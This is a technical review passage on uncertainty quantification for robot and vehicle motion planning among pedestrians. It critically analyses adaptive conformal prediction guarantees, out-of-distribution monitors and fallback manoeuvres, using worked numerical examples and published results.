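where e_t is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ is a learning rate.

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss. Three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. The region is unbounded when the level is below zero, so a fourth miss in a row is impossible. At a quarter of a second per step, the three misses take 0.75 seconds, during which a pedestrian moving at 1.8 metres per second covers 1.35 metres. The region then stays unbounded for seven steps, during which a planner that has to avoid it has no permitted path.

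### A limit on average misses

The long-run guarantee needs only simple arithmetic. If M of the first T forecasts miss, the rule has changed the level by γ(δT − M) in total. The level can never fall below −γ, because a miss lowers it by less than γ and no miss can happen once it is negative. Rearranging gives

M ≤ δT + (δ_1 + γ)/γ.

For 200 steps with the values above, that is 20 + 3 = 23 misses. Over longer periods the extra 3 matter less, and the share of misses approaches 10 percent.

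The argument holds however people move, even if they react to the robot or deliberately try to defeat its forecasts, so it does not need exchangeability. No other guarantee described so far covers interaction-induced shift without assuming a limit on how strongly people react.

However, the adjustment limits only the average miss rate over time, so misses can cluster. Starting from a level of 0.1, at most three can occur in a row, but after a calm period the run can be much longer. Suppose the calibration scores come from moving pedestrians, and a pedestrian stands at the kerb for 178 steps, or about 45 seconds. A stationary person is easy to forecast, so every forecast is a hit, the level climbs to 0.99 and the region shrinks to almost nothing. If the pedestrian then bolts across the road faster than anyone in the calibration data, the next 22 forecasts can all miss, over a period of 5.5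 seconds. Replacing old scores with recent ones would usually shorten the run, because the new, larger errors would soon enter the calculation.

A method can also achieve high average coverage with bad regions. If it drew an unbounded region nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time, it would have exactly 90 percent coverage. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) acknowledge a milder form of this criticism, that the level may swing between too high and too low so that the errors cancel out.

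The learning rate determines how fast the method responds. The table uses a target miss rate of 10 percent, a starting level of 0.1, quarter-second steps and a pedestrian moving at 1.8 metres per second.

| Learning rate | Misses in a row before the region is unbounded | Distance covered meanwhile | Steps it then stays unbounded | Limit on misses in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 10.35 m | 7 | 41 |
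| 0.05 | 3 | 1.35 m | 7 | 23 |
| 0.128 | 1 | 0.45 m | 2 | 21 |

Gibbs and Candès used the slowest of these rates in 2021 to predict how much share prices would move each day. Coverage averaged over two years of trading stayed near 90 percent, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed. That average may be enough for a trader, but it can hide a run of misses during which a robot can hit somebody. The fastest rate reacts after one miss, but it would leave the planner without a path after many harmless errors.

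### Planning with changing regions

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) combines adaptive conformal prediction with model predictive control. At each time step, the software updates the radius of the prediction region separately for each number of steps ahead.

Their theorem guarantees that the probability of the robot keeping its clearance at each step, averaged over T steps, is at least 1 − δ − (δ_1 + γ)/(Tγ), or 88.5 percent in the 200-step example. Lindemann and colleagues' earlier guarantee for a fixed radius was much stronger where its assumptions held, because it limited the chance of any violation during a whole trip. The adaptive guarantee would still hold if the robot came too close to somebody on every trip, provided this happened in few enough steps. It assumes that the planner always finds a path.

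In their simulations, that assumption often failed. A drone had to dodge a thrown frisbee, planning half a second ahead and replanning 20 times a second. The predictor's motion model was simpler than a frisbee's real flight, so its errors changed along the way. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and compared the adaptive regions with two other ways of estimating uncertainty: bootstrapping, which resamples past errors, and an extended Kalman filter, which treats errors as following a bell curve. The table shows the results for a target of 2.5 percent misses.

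| Method | Planner found a path | Avoided the frisbee, if a path was found | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive regions | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that their drone dodged the frisbee while staying closer to it. But the drone found a path and avoided the frisbee in only about 83 percent of all runs, compared with 97 percent for the Kalman filter. They blame sudden changes in the size of the regions when the learning rate is too high. A position that was acceptable at one step can be inside a larger region at the next, leaving the drone too little time to get out. They suggest adding a backup controller for these cases.

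A frisbee can't react to a drone or choose a new path, so this is a limited test of unfamiliar behaviour. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of real pedestrians instead. Its simulated robot moved on a grid, and a safety filter removed any action that could take it into a prediction region. In nine settings with 35 to 200 pedestrians, the robot kept the required distance 95.1 to 98.8 percent of the time, against a target of 95 percent. It did so 93.1 to 96.9 percent of the time when the filter used the same forecasts without regions around them.

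The 95 percent target is an average over time, so meeting it does not rule out frequent violations. In the busiest scene, the robot met the target, but its closest approach averaged only about a quarter of a grid cell. It was supposed to stay at least half a cell from everyone, so it must have broken that rule on most trips.

The working error level probably contributed little to these results. With 30 recent errors, a 5 percent target and a learning rate of 0.0008, the radius is the largest of the 30 errors. If the working level starts at the target, it would take about two dozen misses in a row to make the region unbounded, or more than 350 hits in a row to switch the radius to the second-largest error. The regions adapted mainly because new errors replaced old ones. The recorded pedestrians also could not respond to the robot, so the experiment did not test the method's main theoretical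 advantage.

### Delayed feedback

A forecast for five steps ahead can be checked only five steps later. Once the error is known, Dixit and colleagues compare it with the current radius for forecasts that far ahead, rather than the radius the robot was using when it made the forecast. This gives a reasonable estimate, but their theorem covers only the one-step regions.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) prove a guarantee for longer forecasts by checking the regions the software actually issued. With a five-step delay, the level at step 6 depends on the result from step 1, the level at step 7 on the result from step 2, and so on. The method therefore splits into five independent sequences, each updated once every five steps.

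In the running example, each sequence can miss three times before its region becomes unbounded, so the robot could have 15 misses in a row instead of 3. Those 15 misses would last 3.75 seconds, long enough for the pedestrian to cover 6.75 metres. Over 200 steps, each sequence could miss up to 7 times, for a total of 35 misses instead of 23.

El Halabi and Brandt also simulated sudden changes in the errors. Longer delays generally produced deeper drops in coverage, but not always slower recovery. After one large shift, coverage over the latest 100 steps took 131 steps to return to 89 percent with a delay of 5, and 114 steps with a delay of 40. They had chosen the best learning rate for each delay, and the higher rates for the longest delays probably sped up recovery. At a quarter of a second per step, even the shorter recovery would take 28 seconds. Some of that time comes from the 100-step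 average, which stays low until the early misses drop out of it.

Their other simulations suggest comparing the delay with how long errors stay similar. Fast learning narrowed the regions when one error predicted the next well and this similarity lasted longer than the delay, but it mostly added noise when the delay was longer. A robot could therefore adapt to somebody who walks unusually fast for a whole block, but not to somebody who swerves for half a second, because the swerve ends before the robot can check a forecast made 1.25 seconds ahead. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) tries to use this similarity directly by predicting part of the next error from earlier ones.

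### Capping the radius

A planner can't use an unbounded region, so the software needs a maximum radius. Dixit and colleagues point out that physical limits on an obstacle's acceleration in one step provide one. If neither actual nor forecast speeds exceed 3 metres per second, a quarter-second forecast can be wrong by at most 1.5 metres. A region with that radius always contains the true position, so the cap doesn't reduce coverage. For a two-second forecast, however, the cap would be 12 metres, which is as impractical as the worst-case reachable sets described earlier.

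Dixit and colleagues also stop the working level from falling below zero, which undermines their theorem. Under the original rule, a level of −0.035 must be offset by seven hits. If the software resets the level to zero, another miss becomes possible after only one hit. A pedestrian whose prediction errors kept growing could then be outside the region at every other step, a miss rate of 50 percent. Engineers can avoid this by capping the radius instead of limiting the level.

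A cap below the largest possible error removes the guarantee. In their crowd simulations, Li and colleagues limit circular regions to a radius of 1 metre, and elliptical regions to the same area, which leaves the robot more room to move. If forecasts for one pedestrian are always wrong by 1.2 metres, that pedestrian will always be outside the capped circle. The software may keep calculating a larger radius, but the robot never uses it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the 90 percent target is no longer guaranteed.

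### Adjusting the radius directly

Updating the radius directly, instead of a quantile, also avoids unbounded regions. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in GenSafeNav, the policy with circular regions from the crowd tests described earlier. For a 90 percent target, each miss increases the radius by 0.9γ and each hit reduces it by 0.1γ, where γ is now in metres.

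With γ = 0.05, each miss adds 4.5 centimetres to the circle's radius. The circle never suddenly fills the street, but it needs eight misses, or two seconds, to grow from a radius of 10 centimetres to 46.

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves a long-run bound for direct updates of this kind if the outcomes are bounded. If no forecast can be wrong by more than 1 metre, the same argument gives a limit of 41 misses in 200 steps at this learning rate. A five-step delay raises the limit only to 45, because the method keeps one running value instead of splitting into separate sequences. Guo and colleagues use a variant that also responds to the accumulated excess of misses.

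GenSafeNav keeps a separate radius for each pedestrian, so it can give a jogger a large circle and someone waiting at a bus stop a small one. But it has to observe a person before it can adapt to them. If somebody appears 5 metres ahead and walks towards the robot at 1.8 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second, they meet after seven time steps. The initial radius then matters more than any later correction, so engineers still need good calibration data.

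### Several learning rates at once

No single learning rate suits both a steady crowd and a sudden rush. The 2022 method of Gibbs and Candès runs eight copies of the update in parallel, with rates from 0.001 to 0.128. It gives more weight to copies whose recent regions fitted the errors better. It also gives every copy a small minimum weight, so that one with a high rate can quickly become dominant when conditions change.

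In simulations with sudden jumps, this method raised its average learning rate when the jumps became larger and lowered it when they became smaller. An older method, which evaluated the copies on their whole history, was slow to raise its rate and never lowered it again. When nothing changed, the new method did slightly worse than the alternatives because it never settled on one level.

The extra flexibility weakens the long-run guarantee. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage approaches the target exactly if the method gradually reacts less to recent performance, but they advise against this because it makes the method slow to adapt. With the fixed settings they recommend, their bound on the long-run deviation from the target is far more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. They also prove a bound on the error over shorter periods, which depends on how quickly conditions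 change. In their experiments, the long-run deviation was too small to matter in practice.

Both GenSafeNav and the policy from Li and colleagues use this approach. For a 90 percent region, the score should penalise each metre a person is outside the region nine times as heavily as each metre of unnecessary radius. The formula printed in the GenSafeNav paper reverses these weights, which would favour copies with regions that are too small. This may be only a misprint, but if the code contains the same formula, it could explain some of the missed positions in the next set of results.

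### Coverage in unfamiliar crowds

In the crossing-flow test, where their policy reached its goal in about 78 percent of episodes, Li and colleagues measured how often their regions contained the pedestrians' true positions. The target was 90 percent. The table shows the results for one-step forecasts, with the average area of the regions in brackets.

| Time in the episode | Circles | Ellipses |
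|---|---|---|
| Step 10 (2.5 s) | 88.03% (0.10 m²) | 88.40% (0.09 m²) |
| Step 40 (10 s) | 52.28% (1.07 m²) | 74.03% (0.56 m²) |
| Step 80 (20 s) | 91.38% (2.06 m²) | 89.66% (0.45 m²) |

At step 40, the circles missed almost half of all positions even though they had already grown to ten times their earlier area. Coverage dropped similarly in merging flow, to 59 percent for circles and 68 percent for ellipses. Averaged over all steps, one-step coverage in crossing flow was 77 percent for circles and 81 percent for ellipses, so coverage was below the target for more than a brief moment.

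The 1-metre cap probably did not cause the drop. At the speeds in this test, a pedestrian covers at most 46 centimetres per step, so even a forecast at the same speed in the opposite direction would be off by only 93 centimetres. The cap should also affect two-step forecasts more, but their coverage at step 40 was higher, at 68 percent for circles. Slow adaptation is a more likely explanation. By then, the average circle was large enough to contain everywhere a pedestrian could walk in one step, which suggests that some pedestrians' circles were much larger than necessary and others' were far too small.

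The apparent recovery by step 80 is weak evidence. Successful trips in this test took 17 to 19 seconds on average, so most episodes had probably ended by then, either at the goal or in a collision. All four coverage figures for step 80 in crossing flow, including those for two-step forecasts, are multiples of 1/58, so they may come from as few as 58 forecasts. The difference between 91.38 and 89.66 percent would then be a single forecast.

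### How the ellipses adapt

To shape an ellipse, the software records the direction and size of each past error e for a pedestrian and calculates

M = (I + Σ e eᵀ)/(1 + n),

where n is the number of errors and I is the identity matrix, which makes the region start as a circle. The ellipse is longest in the direction where M is largest. The software rescales M so that it determines only the shape, and uses the adaptive update to set the overall size.

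Suppose the forecasts for one pedestrian are typically wrong by 40 centimetres along the path and 10 centimetres sideways. After 10 errors, the ellipse is about 1.5 times as long as it is wide. After 40, it is 2.3 times as long, and the ratio slowly approaches 4. This may be why circles and ellipses performed almost identically at step 10. The sum also gives old errors the same weight as new ones, so if the pedestrian turns a corner, the ellipse may keep its old shape for some time.

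Even so, the ellipses had better average coverage than the circles in both crossing and merging flow, with 60 percent less area.

### Training a policy to use the regions

Larger regions make a robot safer only if they change what it does. Yao and colleagues tested this by training three versions of the same policy network. One received no information about uncertainty, one received the adaptive radii as an extra input, and the third, GenSafeNav, received the radii and was also penalized during training for entering the regions. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over three training runs.

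| Crowd | No radii | Radii as input | Radii and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 7.3 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| One in five can move at up to 2 m/s | 25.8 | 23.0 | 12.8 |
| Pedestrians in tight groups | 28.9 | 16.9 | 5.7 |

With fast pedestrians, the radii alone made less difference than the variation between training runs, while adding the penalty nearly halved the collisions. Apparently, a policy can learn to ignore a warning if it isn't penalized for doing so. The radii alone seemed to help more with groups, although those results varied widely between runs.

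The penalised policy did about as well when Yao and colleagues replaced its learned predictor with one that assumes pedestrians keep their current velocity. With that predictor, 12.8 percent of episodes with fast pedestrians and 5.4 percent of those with groups ended in a collision. In this simulator at least, adapting to prediction errors mattered more than using a sophisticated predictor.

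## Detecting unfamiliar behaviour and falling back

A robot can resize its prediction regions when its forecasts start to fail. It can also run a monitor, a program that estimates whether nearby people still behave like those in the training data, and switch to a more cautious manoeuvre when they don't. Switching helps only if the robot still has room to carry out the manoeuvre.

### How much time a monitor has

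Suppose a pedestrian 5 metres ahead of the delivery robot unexpectedly turns and walks straight at it at 1.8 metres per second. As before, the robot moves at 1 metre per second and needs one second and half a metre to stop. They touch when their centres are 0.6 metres apart, so they can close 4.4 metres before touching. During braking they close 2.3 metres, 0.5 from the robot and 1.8 from the pedestrian. Before braking they close the other 2.1 metres at 2.8 metres per second, so the monitor has 0.75 seconds to trigger the brakes, or three observations a quarter of a second apart. If it takes a full second, the robot is still moving when they touch.

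The faster a vehicle is moving, the farther it travels during any delay before braking. The Uber car in Tempe needed about 42 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and each half-second of delay would have added another 10 metres.

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) evaluates monitors by how long they take to detect unfamiliar behaviour and how often they raise false alarms. A more sensitive monitor detects the behaviour sooner but raises more false alarms.

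### Disagreement among models

One early approach uses disagreement among several networks as the warning signal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) trained five networks to predict the chance that each of 11 manoeuvres would end in a collision. They ran each network 20 times, randomly switching off about 30 percent of its units each time, and measured the variance of the 100 predictions. The controller chose the manoeuvre with the lowest weighted sum of collision probability, variance and time to the goal. The robot therefore steered away from places where the networks disagreed, without an explicit alarm.

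The networks were trained with one simulated agent that followed a reciprocal avoidance rule like ORCA. The average uncertainty was 0.36 in familiar conditions, 0.82 with noise added to the observations, and 2.41 with the other agent's position hidden. In three of the four tests with corrupted observations, the robot had fewer collisions than a version that ignored uncertainty.

But when the researchers replaced the cooperative agent with an uncooperative one, the uncertainty did not rise significantly. This suggests that the method was better at detecting faulty sensors than at detecting people who don't yield. The researchers say the networks may have been overconfident, or the uncooperative agent may not have looked unfamiliar, because cooperative agents also walk straight while they are far away.

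If the second explanation is right, a better network would not help much. In the earlier head-on example, a pedestrian who yields moves aside at 0.2 metres per second. After half a second, they are only 10 centimetres from where they would be if they hadn't yielded, a difference that is hard to distinguish from measurement noise.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement among several networks to choose a car's own path. Each network rated how likely a human expert would be to drive each candidate path, and the car took the path whose lowest rating was highest. On simulated roundabouts, which the training data did not include, this method succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a comparable single network. The researchers also recorded the disagreement four seconds before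 each of 50 crashes and found it a useful warning sign. However, these tests used unfamiliar road layouts, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar drivers or pedestrians.

### Recent forecast errors

A monitor can instead compare earlier forecasts with what people did. The usual method is a cumulative sum, which accumulates small signs of trouble. Suppose a predictor is normally wrong by about 0.3 metres. At each step, the monitor adds the latest error minus 0.5 metres to a running total that can't fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total exceeds 1 metre. If the errors jump to 0.8 metres, the total grows by 0.3 metres per step and the alarm comes at the fourth step, one second after the change, which is too late for the delivery robot above. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, the alarm comes at the second step, but two errors of 0.8 metres in a row also trigger it when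 people are behaving normally.

In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that prediction errors in normal traffic switch between a low and a high level. The high level accounted for 6 to 42 percent of errors, depending on the predictor and dataset. A threshold that suits a motorway would therefore cause constant alarms in a city centre. Their monitor estimates the current level from the latest error and adjusts its threshold to match. This should reduce false alarms, but the monitor may also classify unfamiliar behaviour as ordinary difficult traffic.

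Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, compare pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs that occur in familiar traffic, which also reveals changes in how often the errors switch between levels. They report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar case higher than a familiar one, which is 50 percent for guessing. Their method scored 93 percent on motorway data, 89 percent on mixed city traffic and 84 percent on ApolloScape, a dataset of less orderly streets. Their earlier method scored 88, 82 and 77 percent.

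Despite these scores, the new monitor still raises many false alarms. With a threshold that catches 95 percent of unfamiliar cases, it also flags 24 percent of familiar cases on the motorway and 39 percent on ApolloScape. The pavement robot's surroundings are more like ApolloScape, which includes areas crowded with pedestrians.

The method's guarantees cover the average detection delay and the average time between false alarms. They hold only if the new errors differ from the familiar ones by more than an offset that engineers choose in advance, so a smaller shift can go undetected. Processing errors in blocks adds delay, as does waiting three seconds for an error averaged over a three-second forecast. Errors from shorter forecasts are available sooner, but they are smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

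### Forecasting part of the past

*Forecasting the Past* avoids waiting for the future by testing the predictor on motion that the robot has already observed:

1. Engineers keep the first part of a trained predictor, which summarises a track, and attach a new output network.
2. They train this network to forecast the second half of each observed track from the first half.
3. In operation, the software makes the same forecast for a new agent and compares it with the observed second half.
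4. It calculates how strongly the forecasting loss would change if the input to the network's last layer changed slightly. The size of this gradient is the warning score.

The table shows the AUROC in percent. On the Shifts dataset, which has 5 seconds of observed motion per scene, the unfamiliar scenes came from new cities or from rain, sleet and snow. On Argoverse, the researchers removed certain manoeuvres from the training data and then tried to detect them. In the simulated Highway tests, they tried to detect collisions one second before impact. The other methods included ensembles, networks that reconstruct a track, and standard statistical tests for unusual inputs, though not every test included all of them.

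| Test | Best other method | *Forecasting the Past* |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts: new cities and weather | 56.8 | 71.0 |
| Argoverse: right turns | 61.0 | 71.3 |
| Argoverse: left turns | 55.2 | 70.3 |
| Argoverse: high speeds | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Highway: merging | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Highway: intersection | 67.9 | 96.1 |
| Highway: roundabout | 91.1 | 95.8 |

On Shifts, ensembles of five networks based on the approach of Filos and colleagues scored 51 to 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The plain forecasting loss scored 51 percent, so the improvement came from using the gradient. The method takes about 3 or 4 milliseconds per step.

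On Argoverse, unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of what happened on Shifts. The researchers suspect that training had not converged. Scoring above 70 percent seems to require treating low values as the warning on Argoverse and high values as the warning on Shifts. This is a serious problem because an engineer with no examples of the unfamiliar behaviour would not know which to use.

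The Highway scores are impressive, but the monitor may detect imminent danger more than unfamiliar drivers. It learned from 10,000 collision-free episodes, and a second before a crash the cars may already be unusually close or swerving. One second also leaves little time to brake. At the limit of 7 metres per second squared in Uber's software, a car can stop within a second only if it is travelling at 7 metres per second (about 16 mph) or less.

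### Widening the forecast as a person departs from it

Confidence-aware prediction replaces the alarm with a gradual change in the forecast. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a model in which people walk towards a goal. The probability that a person in position x takes step u is

P(u | x) ∝ exp(β · Q(x, u)),

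where Q is minus the distance the person will have walked on reaching the goal, if they start with that step. The number β measures how well the model describes this person. When it is high, the forecast is a narrow path to the goal. When it is zero, every step is equally likely.

The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every observation. Suppose β can only be 10 or 0.05, both values start out equally likely, and a person can take one-metre steps in four directions. If the person starts 8 metres from the goal and takes three steps towards it, the probability of the high value rises to 98 percent. If the next step is sideways, that probability falls to 0.4 percent. The forecast immediately spreads out, and the robot plans a wider detour. Older observations gradually count for less, so the probability of the high value can recover.

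Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's model, the drone stayed further from them and reached its goal sooner when it adjusted β than when it used a fixed high or low value. When people walked to an unknown destination, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted β was several seconds faster. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work.

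Even when its confidence in the model is low, the robot does not plan for the worst case. With β near zero, the model forecasts a random walk, in which a person typically ends up only 3 step-lengths from where they started after 9 steps. A person who walks straight towards a goal missing from the model ends up 9 step-lengths away, which is very unlikely under the forecast. The robot has to correct for this by replanning.

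The safety calculation is also somewhat optimistic, because it uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as the estimate for the whole path, and the true probability can be higher. Fisac and colleagues assume that people don't react to the robot, and the walkers they used were replayed recordings that couldn't react.

### Guaranteed miss rates

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, designed a driver warning system that limits the share of dangerous situations it misses. They collect situations in which another car came too close and look up the distance a predictor had forecast in each. The system then sets a warning threshold high enough to have caught nearly all of them. To keep the miss rate at or below 5 percent, it needs at least 20 dangerous examples, and about 30 work well in practice. With fewer than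 20, it has to warn every time.

The guarantee assumes that the new situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones, so it has the same weakness as the conformal safety margin. In tests on two driving datasets, the miss rate stayed within its limit, and on nuScenes well under 1 percent of safe situations triggered a warning. But the researchers had pooled and shuffled the data before splitting them, which guaranteed that the assumption held.

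The system's threshold depends only on dangerous examples, so its guarantee still holds if danger becomes more or less common, but not if new kinds of danger appear. Suppose that in a new city, 10 percent of dangerous situations involve pedestrians who bolt from the kerb, and the predictor forecasts that all of them will stay there. If the system misses all of these situations and 5 percent of the rest, its miss rate is 14.5 percent. Luo and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work, but point out that engineers need only a few dozen dangerous examples to recalibrate.

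A limit on false alarms is much easier to justify than a limit on misses. Engineers can measure false alarms using familiar data alone, but to measure misses they need examples of the behaviour that the monitor is supposed to catch, and no calibration set contains examples of behaviour that nobody has recorded.

### Checking each plan before carrying it out

A monitor also needs a response to its own warnings. CoCoNav, the 2026 system from Guo and colleagues, checks the robot's plan directly instead of first deciding whether a pedestrian is unusual. It repeats these steps:

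1. It adjusts its error bounds with a variant of the adaptive update rule described earlier.
2. It plans with soft constraints, which penalise paths close to pedestrians but don't forbid them. The planner can therefore return a path even when the error bounds cover every route.
3. It checks this path. At every step, the robot must keep its required clearance from each forecast position, plus the error bound.
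4. If the path fails, it applies the same check to a set of prepared alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down, or braking while turning. It chooses among those that pass, favouring large margins and smooth, slow motion.
5. If none passes, the robot brakes as hard as its limits allow. The software checks this too, and if braking also fails, it records that no action was certified.

The error bound combines the errors for all pedestrians by adding their squares and taking the square root. If the forecasts for 12 people are each wrong by 20 centimetres, the combined error is 69 centimetres, and the robot applies a bound based on that combined error to each person. The margins therefore tend to grow with the size of the crowd.

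Guo and colleagues prove that over T steps,

share of steps with too little clearance ≤ δ + r_T + B + N,

where δ is the target miss rate, r_T is a term that shrinks over time, B is the share of steps with a lost or missing pedestrian track, and N is the share with no certified action. With a δ of 10 percent, lost tracks in 2 percent of steps and no certified action in 15 percent, the limit is 27 percent plus r_T.

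Unlike guarantees that assume a safe path always exists, this one allows for dangerous moments, but it counts them without preventing them. An unfamiliar crowd would probably enlarge the error bounds and so raise N, which weakens the guarantee when it is most needed. The robot also can't measure B by itself, because it has no data on pedestrians it has failed to detect.

The remaining term, r_T, shrinks very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/ln T. Its size depends on a tuning constant; if the constant is 1, r_T is still 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 after a million. Like the earlier adaptive guarantees, the bound also limits only an average over time.

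### CoCoNav's results

Guo and colleagues tested the system in a simulated 10-by-10-metre area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians. The crowd walked towards the robot, across its path or in random directions. They ran 10 trials in each of the nine settings. The robot reached its goal in 83 of the 90 trials and collided in 2.

With 12 pedestrians crossing its path, CoCoNav succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, while MPPI and a planner that reacts only to current positions each succeeded in 1 of 10. A planner based on the adaptive regions of Dixit and colleagues had few collisions but often ran out of time. With 8 pedestrians walking towards the robot, that planner never succeeded and took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav.

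The overall advantage is too large to be luck, but the individual collision rates are very uncertain. No collisions in 10 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 percent. With 8 pedestrians moving in random directions, CoCoNav had one collision in the main experiment and a 20 percent collision rate in a separate one. Its success rate was still 100 percent both times, because a trip counts as a success even if the robot hits someone on the way.

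The separate experiment also tested what the check adds. With soft planning alone, the robot took 26.8 seconds, and its closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.52 metres. With the check, these figures rose to 28.8 seconds and 0.56 metres. The 4-centimetre gain could be chance if each version had only 10 trials. Both distances are below 0.60 metres, the combined radius the planner uses for the robot and a pedestrian. If they were measured between centres, the robot must have broken its clearance rule on many trips.

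The predictor had learned from recordings of real pedestrians, so the simulated ones were unfamiliar to some extent, but the study doesn't measure how much. The researchers also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot with a laser scanner and a camera, planning 50 times a second on the robot's onboard computer. This shows that the system can run on a real robot, but they report no success or collision rates for these runs, so its safety on the robot is unknown.

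### When braking makes things worse

Most fallbacks end in braking, which assumes that a stationary robot is safe. Lütjens and colleagues chose not to reward low speed in their controller, because slowing down can be dangerous on a motorway or near someone hostile. In two of the crashes described earlier, a Cruise robotaxi braked in the middle of a turn and a Zoox test car braked in front of a motorcycle.

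Braking can also cause a collision on a pavement. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, and a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres per second will cross its path in two seconds, 1 metre ahead of where the robot is now. The pedestrian expects to pass behind it. If the robot keeps going, they come no closer than about 0.8 metres. If it brakes, it stops after 0.5 metres, and the pedestrian's route passes 0.5 metres from its centre. That is less than their combined radius, so they collide unless the pedestrian reacts.

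CoCoNav's check would reject braking in this example if the forecast were accurate. But the check uses the same forecast for every manoeuvre, so it doesn't account for how people respond to a sudden stop. It also tests the fallback against forecasts that may already be inaccurate, and the adaptive bounds compensate for this only after they have grown.

Another option is to hand control to a person. Filos and colleagues propose this when their networks disagree strongly, and they use the person's driving to retrain the networks. The person has to be paying attention, and the operator in Tempe was not.

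### The cost of false alarms

Unfamiliar behaviour is rare, so most alarms will be false even with a fairly good monitor. On motorway data, Guo and Su's monitor catches 95 percent of unfamiliar cases and flags 24 percent of ordinary ones. At those rates, if 1 in 1,000 encounters involved unfamiliar behaviour, the monitor would raise about 250 false alarms for each real one. A robot that stopped at every alarm would make little progress, much like one that stops moving because its prediction regions are too large, and people nearby would have to cope with the unexpected stops.

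False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. If the delivery robot slows to half a metre per second when a monitor detects only weak signs of unfamiliar behaviour, it can stop in half a second and about 13 centimetres. With the pedestrian walking straight at it from 5 metres away, there are then about 1.5 seconds to confirm the alarm, twice as long as before. A false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds, and slowing down is less likely to surprise anyone than a sudden stop.
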